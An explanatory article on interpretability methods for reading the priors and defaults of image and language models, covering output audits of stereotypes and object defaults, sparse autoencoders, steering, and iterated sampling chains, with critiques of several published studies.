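# Reading the priors of generative foundation models: feature visualisation, dimensionality reduction and comparison across layers

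## What a generative model's prior is, and how much of the model can be seen

A generative foundation model is a large neural network trained on a wide range of data to produce new images, text, sound or other data on request. Examples include Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into pictures, and the language models behind chatbots. A request never specifies every detail of the result, so the model fills in the rest from what it learned in training. Researchers call this contribution the model's prior. Methods for reading the prior belong to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

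The prompt "capital letter a" does not specify a colour, yet a picture of a letter must have one. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) gives this prompt as an example, with the question "What color is the capital letter A?" and the answer "Dark green". The green must have come from something other than the words of the prompt. The paper separates such questions from those that the prompt itself answers, such as what a person is repairing when the prompt mentions a bicycle.

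One green letter is weak evidence about the model, though. Yamamoto and colleagues generated only one picture per prompt, so the model may tend to produce dark green letters, or the colour may have come from the random start of that run. Generating a few hundred letters and counting the dark green ones would show how often the model produces them.

### Four meanings of "prior"

In statistics a prior is a probability distribution: how likely each possibility is before any evidence comes in. For an image model the possibilities are images x and the evidence is the prompt c. Bayes' rule connects them:

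p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of an image when there is no prompt, p(c | x) is how well the prompt fits that image, and p(x | c) is the distribution the model samples from when given the prompt. Suppose "capital letter a" fits a green letter and a black one equally well. Then p(c | x) cancels, and the odds of green against black in the output equal the odds in p(x). This is only approximately true of real models, because they learn p(x | c) directly from captioned pictures. People who write captions probably mention a colour more often when it is unusual, so a caption without a colour suggests an ordinary one. Counting many outputs gives a rough estimate of the distribution, which can be refined for a diffusion model by querying its denoising network, because the network's noise estimates carry information about probability.

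A default is something narrower, the value a model fills in when a prompt leaves an attribute open. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) calls each such choice an implicit decision. One example is the prompt "a photo of flowers", for which the model must choose a colour, a shape and a background. Another, more harmful, is a prompt for a profession that repeatedly produces images of men. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls the same behaviour attribute hallucination, and its examples include a wedding cake that is always tall, tiered and white.

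Only the distribution of a model's outputs shows how strong a default is. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Zaleska and colleagues report a distance of 0.564 between the gender distribution of the generated pictures and a reference distribution. If the reference is an even split, a single prompt would reach that distance when about nine in ten of its pictures showed the same gender, since √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.566. Sampling outputs is enough to find a default like this, but finding where in the network it arises requires access to the internals.

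The word "default" is also used for the images a model returns when it fails to recognise a prompt. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) studies these images in Midjourney, a commercial image service. For example, "pagpag", the Tagalog word for a dish of scavenged leftovers, may produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face, and unrelated prompts produce very similar pictures. This use of "default" differs from the earlier one because the prompt does specify something, but the model can't connect it to anything it has learned.

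Some authors use "prior" to mean the general knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) use "visual priors" to mean knowledge that a language model gains from text alone and that makes it easier to teach the model to handle images later. They state that they do not mean a Bayesian distribution or a hand-crafted bias. They tested for these priors by training language models from scratch, attaching a vision encoder (a network that turns images into vectors) and fine-tuning the combination on a fairly small set of image data. In one experiment they trained 16 models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single kind of text. The models that did best on vision-centred questions, all scoring above 42%, were trained on either reasoning-heavy text, such as code and mathematics, or text that describes the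 visible world, such as writing about art and food.

A probe, which is a simple predictor that reads a chosen property from a model's internals, can show that a trained model holds knowledge of this kind. Showing where the knowledge came from takes far more computation. Han and colleagues used 500,000 GPU-hours to run more than 100 controlled experiments.

Inductive bias is the preference that architecture and training procedure build into a model regardless of its data. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, which favours local patterns that repeat. A transformer lets any patch of the image draw on any other, so its initial bias towards local patterns is weaker. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram ask which biases are specific to convolutional diffusion models rather than transformer-based ones. The outputs and activations of a single model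 cannot answer this, because data and architecture both shape the same weights. Answering it requires comparing models, ideally two that differ only in architecture, but published models seldom come in such pairs.

It saves trouble to keep the plain word "prior" for the distribution, and to say default, pretrained knowledge or inductive bias for the others.

### How the models generate

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. The usual design has these stages:

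1. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its words in context. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses an encoder of the CLIP type, from a network that learned to match pictures with captions. SANA, a transformer-based model that Zaleska and colleagues also examined, uses a large language model for the job.
2. The sampler, the program that runs the generation, draws random noise in the shape of a latent. A latent is a compressed form of an image, much smaller than the grid of pixels and so cheaper to work on.
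3. The denoising network takes in the noisy latent, the current step and the prompt vectors, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The sampler uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent and feeds it back in. Yamamoto and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 28 such steps.
4. A decoder turns the last latent into pixels.

The denoising network, which has many layers, does most of the computation. In the older U-Net design, convolutional layers shrink the latent to a small "bottleneck" and then expand it again. Newer models cut the latent into patches, often around a thousand, and pass them through a stack of transformer blocks (24 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium). Cross-attention layers carry information from the prompt to positions in the image, and self-attention layers carry it between positions in the image.

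Training explains why this works. The training program takes the latent z₀ of a real image and mixes it with random noise ε:

z_t = α_t · z₀ + σ_t · ε

The numbers α_t and σ_t set how much image and how much noise there is at step t. The network sees z_t and has to output ε, and training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error. Anyone with the network's estimate ε̂ can turn the equation round and compute the clean latent that it implies:

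ẑ₀ = (z_t − σ_t · ε̂) / α_t

At any step, decoding ẑ₀ gives a preview of the finished picture. Early on, α_t is close to zero, so z_t contains almost nothing of an image, and what the preview shows must come mainly from the prompt and from training. In Yamamoto and colleagues' examples from step 6 of 28, the details in question are still blurred or missing.

Step numbers can be confusing when comparing papers because some count in opposite directions. Yamamoto and colleagues count upwards from the noise, so their step 6 is early. Kim and colleagues follow the common convention in which t = 1000 is pure noise and t = 0 is the finished image, so their low-numbered steps are late.

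The colour of the letter A therefore depends on both the random start and the weights. The model produces the same letter in the same colour whenever every random number is fixed. Across different starts, how often each colour appears shows the prior.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rather than by removing noise. It passes the text so far through its layers and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. If the interface exposes the scores, the distribution over the next token is therefore available at every step. A diffusion model does not provide such a list of alternatives with their probabilities.

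Most open-weight image models in wide use are diffusion models, but Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image builds a picture token by token (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*).

### What there is to read inside

A network's weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations are the numbers a layer computes for one input, and they change with every prompt, random start and denoising step. Even after averaging over all positions in the image, Kim and colleagues have 1,280 activations for one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at one step.

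A feature is a quantity that someone computes from the activations and thinks tracks a property of the input or output. It may be a single neuron (one of those 1,280 numbers) or a direction (a weighted sum of many of them). Calling a neuron a "dog feature" is therefore a hypothesis about what it does.

Single neurons can be hard to interpret because some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as dogs and car wheels. A high value then doesn't show which of them is present. Kim and colleagues judge that picking out interpretable parts directly from the raw activations is not viable, so they use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Because only a few directions may be active at once, each tends to respond to something more specific. In their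 SAE, some directions responded to particular breeds, such as the Samoyed, and others to dogs in side profile.

Reading a feature is one thing, and showing that the model uses it is another. Steering tests the second. The experimenter adds a direction to the activations while the picture is forming and looks at what changes. In the version that Zaleska and colleagues use,

H′ = H + α · s

where H is the activations of a chosen layer at a chosen step, s is a direction of length one and α sets the strength and the sign of the push (this α has nothing to do with the α_t above). They get s from a probe that separates, for instance, the runs that ended in pictures of men from those that ended in pictures of women. If pushing along s changes the gender in the picture and leaves the rest alone, the direction plays some part in producing that attribute. A probe's accuracy could never establish this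 without the intervention, because a property can be readable in a layer that has no influence on the outcome.

Where an intervention works can depend on the prompt. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained a related kind of intervention to add spectacles to pictures from SDXL-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion. It worked in the early, shrinking part of the U-Net for a prompt about the lion Simba, but worked best in the late, expanding part for Jack Sparrow. It did not readily work for some other prompts. A steering failure may therefore mean only that the experimenter intervened in the wrong part of the network.

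### Two kinds of black box

People call generative models black boxes for two largely unrelated reasons. Simonen and colleagues use the term for Midjourney because outsiders have no direct access to the model and do not know its training data. Kim and colleagues mainly study Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights anyone can download, but they call diffusion models in general black boxes because, they say, nobody can explain why a harmless prompt sometimes gives an unsafe picture, or why a slight change of wording gives a very different one.

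Publishing the weights of a closed model such as Midjourney would let researchers inspect its internals, but would not by itself explain how the model works. Most interpretability research exists because of that gap. Researchers can also learn about a model's internals without access to them. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that cognitive scientists typically treat people as black boxes and infer their internal representations from patterns of behaviour. The same experimental designs can be used on image models, but they have the same weakness there, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

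### What each level of access can answer

Writers on AI auditing sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they use "grey-box" less consistently than the other two terms. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it means limited access to internals, such as activations or token probabilities, or permission to fine-tune. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to the logs, prompts and tool traces of a deployed system, without the weights.

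Neither version fits diffusion models very well. For them, the useful middle level lets a user give the denoising network any noisy image and read its estimate, but not see the layers. Each level in the table also allows everything in the rows above it.

| Access | Questions it can answer | Section that shows how | Usual models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | What appears when the prompt leaves a detail open? What appears too often, or never? | Reading the prior from outputs alone | Commercial services such as Midjourney and OpenAI's Images 2.6 |
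| Model callable on chosen noisy inputs | What image does the model infer behind a given amount of noise? Which images does it treat as more probable? | Reading a diffusion model's prior from how it removes noise | In practice, diffusion models with downloadable weights |
| Full weights and activations | At which layer and step does an attribute become readable? What does a feature respond to, and does changing it change the picture? | Comparing layers and denoising steps; Reducing activations to a few readable dimensions; Making an image that shows what a feature responds to; Testing whether the picture is right; Putting activations into words | Open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX 3 Image Klein; a developer's own models |

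Most outsiders have the level of access described in the top row. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most current third-party evaluations typically have black-box access, while *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that a company's internal teams may see everything. The top row also covers much of what the public uses. OpenAI provides Images 2.6 through ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and a programming interface (API), and OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion pictures a week through these channels.

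Users can pay for access further down the table. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, sells API access to its December model. Companies can also license FLUX weights and run them on their own machines, according to its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026).

Researchers without such a contract still have plenty of models to study. MiniMax released the weights of an image model in November, as TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights* (2026) reports. Nvidia's token-by-token model came out the same month under a licence for non-commercial research and evaluation. FLUX 3 Image Klein, released in October, has 5.6 billion parameters, and a compressed version runs on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The interpretability studies by Kim and colleagues and by Zaleska and colleagues mostly used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is much older than these models. The layer or step at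 which it fixes a colour may differ in a newer model.

Klein also shows how outputs can mislead. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) notes that users can download the model or call it through the company's API, and that the API version comes with "prompt upsampling". Upsampling of this sort expands a short prompt into a more detailed one before the image model receives it. If a user sends "capital letter a" to such a service, the letter may well come back dark green because the rewritten prompt specified dark green. That default would then come from the rewriting step rather than the image model.

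## Reading the prior from outputs alone

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can estimate its defaults by counting its outputs. If a model returns 300 pictures for "capital letter a" and none of the letters is red, the true share of red letters is probably below 1%, because a model that made 1% of them red would return no red letters in 300 pictures only about one time in twenty. Three or four pictures can't support a claim that something never appears.

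Counting only covers attributes that someone thought to check. Image generators add shadows under animals too often, for example, but few people would put that attribute on a list. An audit can avoid this problem by having a separate vision model draw up the list.

### Comparing generated pictures with real ones

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. The weights of all four are public, but the study used each model only as a function that takes a prompt and returns a picture. The procedure has five steps:

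1. Take 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, the web collection that all four models learned from.
2. Give each caption to the generator and keep the picture that comes back.
3. Pass the real and the generated pictures through DINOv2, a vision network that learned from unlabelled pictures and turns any picture into a list of numbers.
4. Rewrite those numbers with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose dictionary has 32,000 directions. The study calls each direction a concept, and a person can guess what it stands for from the pictures that activate it most.
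5. For each concept, compare the average activation on generated pictures with the average on real ones.

Unlike the SAE that Kim and colleagues used, this one takes DINOv2's activations as input rather than the generator's, so the method needs no access to the generator's internals. If a commercial model's training data is secret, an auditor would have to choose some other set of real pictures, and the results would depend on that choice.

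The score for concept k is

δ(k) = σ(mean activation on generated pictures − mean activation on real pictures)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal averages give 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if it scores below 0.1 and exaggerated if it scores above 0.9, which means a difference of about 2.2 activation units in either direction. Their paper calls the activations "energies" and elsewhere treats high energy as low probability, which would turn the score upside down. The examples fit only if a high score means more activation.

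The score depends on how strongly a concept activates as well as how often it appears. Because these activations can't fall below zero, a concept that averages less than 2.2 on the real pictures can never count as suppressed, even if the generator always leaves it out.

The models suppressed concepts such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. They exaggerated wood-textured backgrounds, palm trees and the shadows under animals, which came out nearly solid black in all four models. Other gaps were specific to one model. For example, Kandinsky left out pans, which the other three drew accurately. The study found no clear case of a concept that only one model exaggerates. In all four models, the distribution had a longer tail on the suppressed side.

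All four generators failed to produce the white of a document even when the caption mentioned it, which is a failure to follow the prompt. A palm tree that no caption asked for would instead be a default. The score doesn't distinguish between the two because it doesn't take the captions into account, so anyone looking for defaults also has to read the captions.

Across the 32,000 concepts, the scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions had a correlation of 0.82, while those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. All four models learned from LAION-5B, so the differences must come from architecture, training or the way each developer filtered the data. Outputs alone can't separate these causes.

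Concepts that were rare in the real pictures tended to have larger gaps. From the formula alone, one would expect smaller gaps, because a rare concept's average is already low and has little room to fall. Repeating the comparison with plain frequencies would be worthwhile.

A small gap may also be a sign of memorisation. Bohacek and colleagues found repeated templates, such as the same outline of a garment, among the generated pictures that most closely matched their real counterparts. They also compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version tuned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs where people preferred one to the other. The tuned version's pictures were closer to the real ones, which they interpret as evidence that DPO brings the model nearer to the training distribution. But the measure compares each picture with the one real picture for that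 caption, so it could improve because the model follows captions better, even if its pictures also became more alike.

The audit will miss any property that DINOv2 barely represents, because no concept in the dictionary will track it. Generated pictures may also have a distinctive texture that shifts the activations even when the content is the same. The authors acknowledge that 10,000 pictures may be too few for the rarest concepts.

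### Prompts that leave something out

Newer audits use prompts that omit an attribute on purpose, whereas web captions omit attributes more or less by accident. For *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) had a language model remove the visual details from human-written captions of everyday objects, so that "A wooden table in a living room" became "A table in a living room". They then had it put details back one at a time. The bare prompts test what the model being audited does by default, and the detailed ones what it can do when asked. The benchmark covers 30 kinds of object, but not people, with 930 bare prompts and 14,641 detailed ones.

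A vision-language model estimates the probability that each picture shows, for instance, "a metal dining table". The score for "metal" is the average probability for metal over the pictures minus the average for the other materials. A score near zero means that metal is about as common as the alternatives.

For bare prompts, all the models strongly favoured passenger planes over military planes, wooden tables over glass tables, and perched birds over flying birds. They could usually draw the rarer option on request, with some strange exceptions. For example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings by default but struggled to do so when the prompt asked for closed wings. A model that produces an attribute by default may therefore not have connected it to the words for it.

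Teotia and colleagues could also inspect the training pictures of one model. They scored those pictures in the same way and found a correlation of 0.85 between the imbalance in the training data and the imbalance in the outputs. Most of these defaults therefore appear to reproduce imbalances in the data. Flying birds were an exception. They were fairly common in the training pictures, but the model rarely drew them unless the prompt asked for them, so adding more of them to the data may not help.

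The results also depend on the sampler's settings, such as guidance, which controls how strongly each picture is pushed towards the prompt. Raising guidance from 2.0 to 7.5 on one model lowered its default diversity from 0.839 to 0.802, where 1 is perfect balance. The smallest model tested (1.5 billion parameters) and the largest (12 billion) differed slightly less, scoring 0.815 and 0.785. An audit that doesn't report its guidance setting therefore omits something about as important as the choice of model.

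Dai, Liu and colleagues studied pictures of people in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (September 2026). They took stereotypes from two collections of sentence pairs used to test language models, and turned each stereotype into three prompts for the same scene. One prompt leaves the attribute open ("a mover helping with relocation"), one specifies the stereotype (a man) and one specifies its opposite (a woman). They generated three pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image, an open-weight model, and used a vision-language model to identify which attribute each picture showed.

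When the attribute was left open, 52% of pictures showed the stereotype and 5% showed the opposite. A second judge, GPT-5.4, answered "neither" more often, which lowered the figures to 37.0% and 3.5%. With almost 5,500 pictures, random variation is small, so the choice of judge is the larger source of uncertainty.

Dai and colleagues began with 4,705 scenes and kept only the 1,831 in which Qwen-Image's pictures already leaned towards the stereotype, so these percentages don't describe ordinary prompts. To check that the leanings weren't just chance, they generated new pictures for 300 of the kept scenes and 300 of the rejected ones. The new pictures leaned towards the stereotype in 61.2% of the kept scenes and 8.7% of the rejected ones, so the defaults are real, but they occur in a minority of the scenes.

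A strong default can override a request for its opposite. In scenes where all three open-prompt pictures showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for its opposite. When asked for the opposite, it drew the stereotype in 31% of pictures. When asked for a woman mover, it drew a man in every picture sampled. Stable Diffusion 3, which played no part in the selection, had an even larger gap between the two rates in its strongest-default scenes, 58.6 percentage points.

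One way to interpret this is with Bayes' rule. If an explicit request ruled out every picture that contradicts it, p(c | x) would be zero for those pictures, and so would their posterior probability, whatever the prior. The wording seems to be weaker evidence than that, so a strong prior can outweigh it. But the grouping shows only a correlation. Captions about women movers are presumably rare, and the model may not have learned to draw what they describe. The object tests by Teotia and colleagues are a useful comparison because the models in those tests usually could draw the unlikely option.

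The benchmark also covers two commercial services, and scores pictures from 0 to 5 for how strongly they show the stereotype. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, compared with 3.39 for Qwen-Image. Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, but returned no picture for about a fifth of requests, mostly those involving race, religion or profession. Both services' scores also reflect anything the service does to a prompt before the image model receives it.

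This kind of audit doesn't work for some attributes. A picture rarely shows someone's nationality or sexual orientation, and the judge answered "neither" for more than 70% of pictures in these categories. We can therefore infer little about the model from a low stereotype rate there.

A prompt set needs a record of what each prompt leaves open. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, the language model that writes the prompts is also instructed to list the attributes each one leaves out. A prompt set also needs a sensible standard for judging how the image model fills in those attributes. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* counts any attribute that the prompt doesn't imply as a hallucination, but a model that draws a table has to give it some material, even if the prompt doesn't imply one. It seems better to measure how lopsided the model's choices are across many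 pictures.

### Iterated chains

When a language model is asked how long a 40-year-old man will live, its answer depends on both the age in the question and the model's prior over lifespans. An iterated chain is meant to isolate the prior. Researchers build each question from the model's previous answer until the first question no longer affects the answers.

Psychologists developed the method for people. Suppose that the respondent has a prior p(h) over hypotheses h, such as possible lifespans, and a likelihood p(d | h), the probability of seeing data d if h is true. Each round has two steps:

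1. The respondent sees data d and answers with a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) · p(h).
2. The experimenter treats that answer as the truth, draws new data from p(d | h) and puts them in the next question.

To see why this leads to the prior, imagine many chains whose current answers happen to follow p(h). Step 2 turns those answers into data with the distribution p(d) = Σ_h p(d | h) · p(h). Step 1 then turns the data into new answers with the distribution

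Σ_d p(h | d) · p(d) = p(h)

So once the answers follow the prior, they continue to follow it. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't fall into a fixed cycle, its answers approach the prior from any starting point. This procedure is Gibbs sampling, which draws each of two unknowns in turn, given the current value of the other.

The proof assumes that each answer is a random draw from the posterior and that the experimenter's likelihood matches the respondent's.

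In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran 100 such chains per task with GPT-4, each 12 rounds long. In the lifespan task, GPT-4 saw a man's current age and predicted his lifespan. The program then picked a new age at random between 1 and that prediction and asked about another man. Other tasks covered film takings, cake baking times, the reigns of pharaohs, the strength of causes and the bias of a coin.

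The resulting distributions mostly resembled those earlier studies had obtained from people, though Zhu and Griffiths could compare them only by eye, from published graphs. GPT-4 did better on the pharaohs than people, who overestimate how long ancient kings reigned. Zhu and Griffiths also ran chains on future events and obtained median years of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

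A recovered prior should predict the model's answers to new questions. Zhu and Griffiths tested this for causal strength by asking GPT-4 for a separate set of judgements. Overall, the recovered prior predicted these little better than a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that produce an effect, its typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the flat prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the flat prior had the slightly smaller error (0.26 against 0.27), although the recovered prior had the better correlation.

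The coin task gave the oddest result. GPT-4 was given the outcome of 10 flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. A program then simulated 10 new flips, using the predicted proportion as the probability of heads, and the outcome went back to GPT-4 for the next round. After 12 rounds, most chains were close to all heads or all tails. Taken at face value, this means that almost every coin is completely biased under GPT-4's prior.

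### A false prior

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model has no expectations about coins and just repeats the proportion it sees. Shown 3 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 30 in 100. The program then simulates 10 flips with a 30% chance of heads and gets, say, 4 heads. The model now predicts 40 in 100, and so on.

Every chain eventually produces a set of simulated flips that is all heads or all tails, and then stays there. A model given 10 heads in 10 flips predicts 100 heads in 100, and a coin simulated with that probability always lands heads. The same happens with tails.

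The starting point determines how many chains end at all heads and how many at all tails. The number of heads is as likely to drift up as down, so its average across many chains stays at 3. Once every chain has finished, each has either 10 heads or none. If a share q has 10, the average is 10q, and 10q = 3 gives q = 0.3, so 30% of chains end at all heads and 70% at all tails. The 30% is the starting proportion and doesn't reflect any belief the respondent had, even though a histogram of the results looks like a strong belief in biased coins.

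Copying alone can move the chains much of the way to all heads or all tails in 12 rounds. If θ is the predicted share of heads, the average of θ(1 − θ) across chains reaches zero only when every chain is at 0 or 1. Each round of copying multiplies this average by 0.9, leaving 28% of its original value after 12 rounds. Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.5, so copying would give peaks of equal height at 0 and 1.

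Cui and Yu's test is to vary the start. Gibbs sampling should reach the same distribution from any reasonable starting point, whereas copying should not. They ran the coin task on six models from every starting count between 0 and 10:

| Model | Does the final distribution depend on the start? | Where the chains end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | All heads or all tails, in the shares that copying predicts |
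| GPT-4o | No | Nearly always all heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | Towards all tails |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | No | Around half heads |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | Mostly low shares of heads |

None of these models is the original GPT-4, so the test doesn't settle what happened in the first study. Splitting the original 100 chains by starting value might settle it.

Every model passed the lifespan task. A model that simply chose the lifespan that best fits the evidence would give the man's current age, and none did. The lifespan results therefore look sounder than the coin results.

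As Cui and Yu point out, the GPT-4o row shows a weakness in the test. This model tends not to predict zero heads, so chains can leave the all-tails state but not the all-heads state, where they all eventually end up. The final distribution is the same from every start, but it is implausible as GPT-4o's prior because it would mean that every coin always lands heads.

A milder failure would be harder to notice. A respondent might have a prior for the coin's bias centred on one half with a standard deviation of 0.15, and combine it correctly with the evidence, but always report its average estimate instead of a random draw. With 10 flips per round, its chains would settle from any start on a distribution that is also centred on one half, but with a standard deviation of only about 0.09. A chain can therefore pass the test without sampling from the prior, although a chain that fails isn't sampling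 from it.

Comparing the result with known training data is a stronger check. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) did this in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*. BERT is an early language model that fills in missing words, and the comparison was possible because it was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. In each chain, they repeatedly blanked out one word of a sentence and had BERT replace it. They then ranked the words in 5,000 of the resulting sentences by frequency. The correlation with the ranking in the training text was 0.75, compared with 0.48 for a rival sampling method. BERT slightly overproduced nouns and underproduced verbs and prepositions.

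BERT learned to predict each word from the others, but nothing in its training made these predictions agree with one another, so blanking out the positions in different fixed orders can lead to different distributions. Yamakoshi and colleagues chose each position at random, which leads to a single distribution. They also had to restart the chains occasionally because some got stuck. For instance, once a sentence contains "Papua New Guinea", the chain is very unlikely to replace any one of the three words.

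### Loops between an image generator and a captioner

An image model can't answer questions, but a second model can describe each picture it makes, and that description can be its next prompt. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a language model that accepts pictures. They wrote 100 varied starting prompts and ran each at seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

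The pictures rarely kept their original subject. One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents, moved to people in a library and ended with a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palaces or city streets at night. The paper describes the results as "visual elevator music" and identifies 12 dominant motifs.

Hintze and colleagues grouped the final descriptions using k-means, a clustering method that sorts items into however many groups the user requests. They chose 12 groups using the "elbow" method, which means finding the point where adding another group stops improving the fit by much. If the fit improves smoothly as groups are added, the choice of that point is partly subjective.

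There is a more specific reason to doubt the count. Analysing each temperature separately gave between 14 and 20 groups, but analysing all 700 runs together gave 12. The paper attributes this to motifs shared across temperatures. Sharing could keep the total from growing, but it can't reduce it. If the runs at one temperature contain 14 distinct motifs, the full set contains at least 14. The number must therefore depend on how coarse the grouping is, and some of the 12 groups are very broad, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery". The convergence is easy to see in the published pictures, but the count shouldn't carry much weight.

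If both models had learned the same joint distribution of pictures and texts, and each sampled from it correctly, the loop would be a Gibbs sampler for that distribution. Two separately trained models don't share a joint distribution, so the endpoint depends on the pair and can't be attributed to either model alone, much as BERT's endpoint depended on the order in which the blanks were filled.

Hintze and colleagues tried to separate the generator's contribution from the captioner's by combining four generators with four captioners and running each pair 40 times. They measured how much the description changed from one round to the next. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variance, the choice of generator 0.2%, and their interaction 0.8%, leaving about 85% unexplained.

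This measure doesn't show that the lighthouses come from the captioner. It tracks how far the text moves in each round, not where it ends up. The captioner also wrote the text being measured, which gave it an obvious advantage. Identifying which model is responsible for the lighthouses would require comparing the final motifs across pairs, and the paper reports only that these vary slightly.

The instructions given to LLaVA are a third possible cause. The researchers told it to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms" in at most 50 words. LLaVA would therefore describe a plain picture of a house in more dramatic terms, and the image generator would then produce a more dramatic picture. A better test of the generator's prior would ask for literal descriptions and check whether the cathedrals still appear. As it stands, the experiment is good evidence that such loops lose their original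 subject, but rather poor evidence about the prior of Stable Diffusion XL.

### Chains that search through pictures

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, use an image generator only to make test pictures. They study Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B, which are multimodal language models that accept both pictures and text. They aim to find out which visual features these models associate with a trustworthy face or a cheap artwork.

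The pictures come from FLUX.1-schnell, fitted with ten sliders for each subject area. Each slider changes one aspect of the picture, such as whether a face has glasses. The researchers trained 64 candidate sliders per area and kept ten whose effects they could recognise. In each trial, a program moves one slider to a random position and generates a new picture. The judge sees the current and new pictures in random order and picks the one that better fits the target word. The chosen picture becomes the current one, and the program moves on to the next slider.

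The mathematics is neat. Let z be the slider settings and ℓ(z) a hidden value for how well the picture fits the word. Suppose that the judge picks the new picture z′ over the old one z with probability

e^ℓ(z′) / (e^ℓ(z) + e^ℓ(z′))

If π(z) is a distribution proportional to e^ℓ(z), the probability of switching from z to z′ is π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)). Multiplying this by π(z) gives an expression that stays the same when z and z′ are swapped, so in the long run moves from z to z′ are as common as moves back. Because of this balance, the chain samples from π, and each choice by the judge is one sampling step.

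The formula for the judge's choices is an assumption, like the posterior draws in the coin task. If the judge always chose the better picture, however slight the difference, the chain would move only to better pictures until it got stuck. The result would show a favourite picture but not how much variation the judge accepts.

The study covers 23 target words, with 10 chains of 2,000 trials for each word and model. On average across the four models, the glasses slider had the strongest association with "intelligent", "hardworking" and "serious" faces, and smiling with "fun" and "trustworthy" ones. As a check, the researchers replaced the pictures with plain colours and ran Qwen3-VL on words such as "lemon" and "lavender", and the chains produced the expected colours.

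Some of the associations are troubling. For "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking", all four models' settings were below the midpoint on the sliders labelled "East Asian" and "Masculine/Receding Hairline". For "criminal", Gemini's setting on the "Masculine/Receding Hairline" slider was 0.87, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

The slider names may be imprecise, because an automatic procedure chose them from lists of candidates. The candidates for the masculine slider also included stubble and crow's feet, so it may be tracking age as much as sex. Those for the glasses slider included three kinds of beard. Cherep and colleagues describe the results as properties of the whole system of generator, sliders and judge, and they did not test whether the preferences carry over into decisions about real people.

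Not all the chains had settled either. R̂, a standard diagnostic, is another form of the vary-the-start test. It compares chains with different starting points and is close to 1 when they agree. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, the median R̂ in each area was between 1.02 and 1.20. Gemini had the most extreme preferences, but many of its chains disagreed, with R̂ above 1.5 for 32% of its sliders on the face tasks and 58% on the art tasks.

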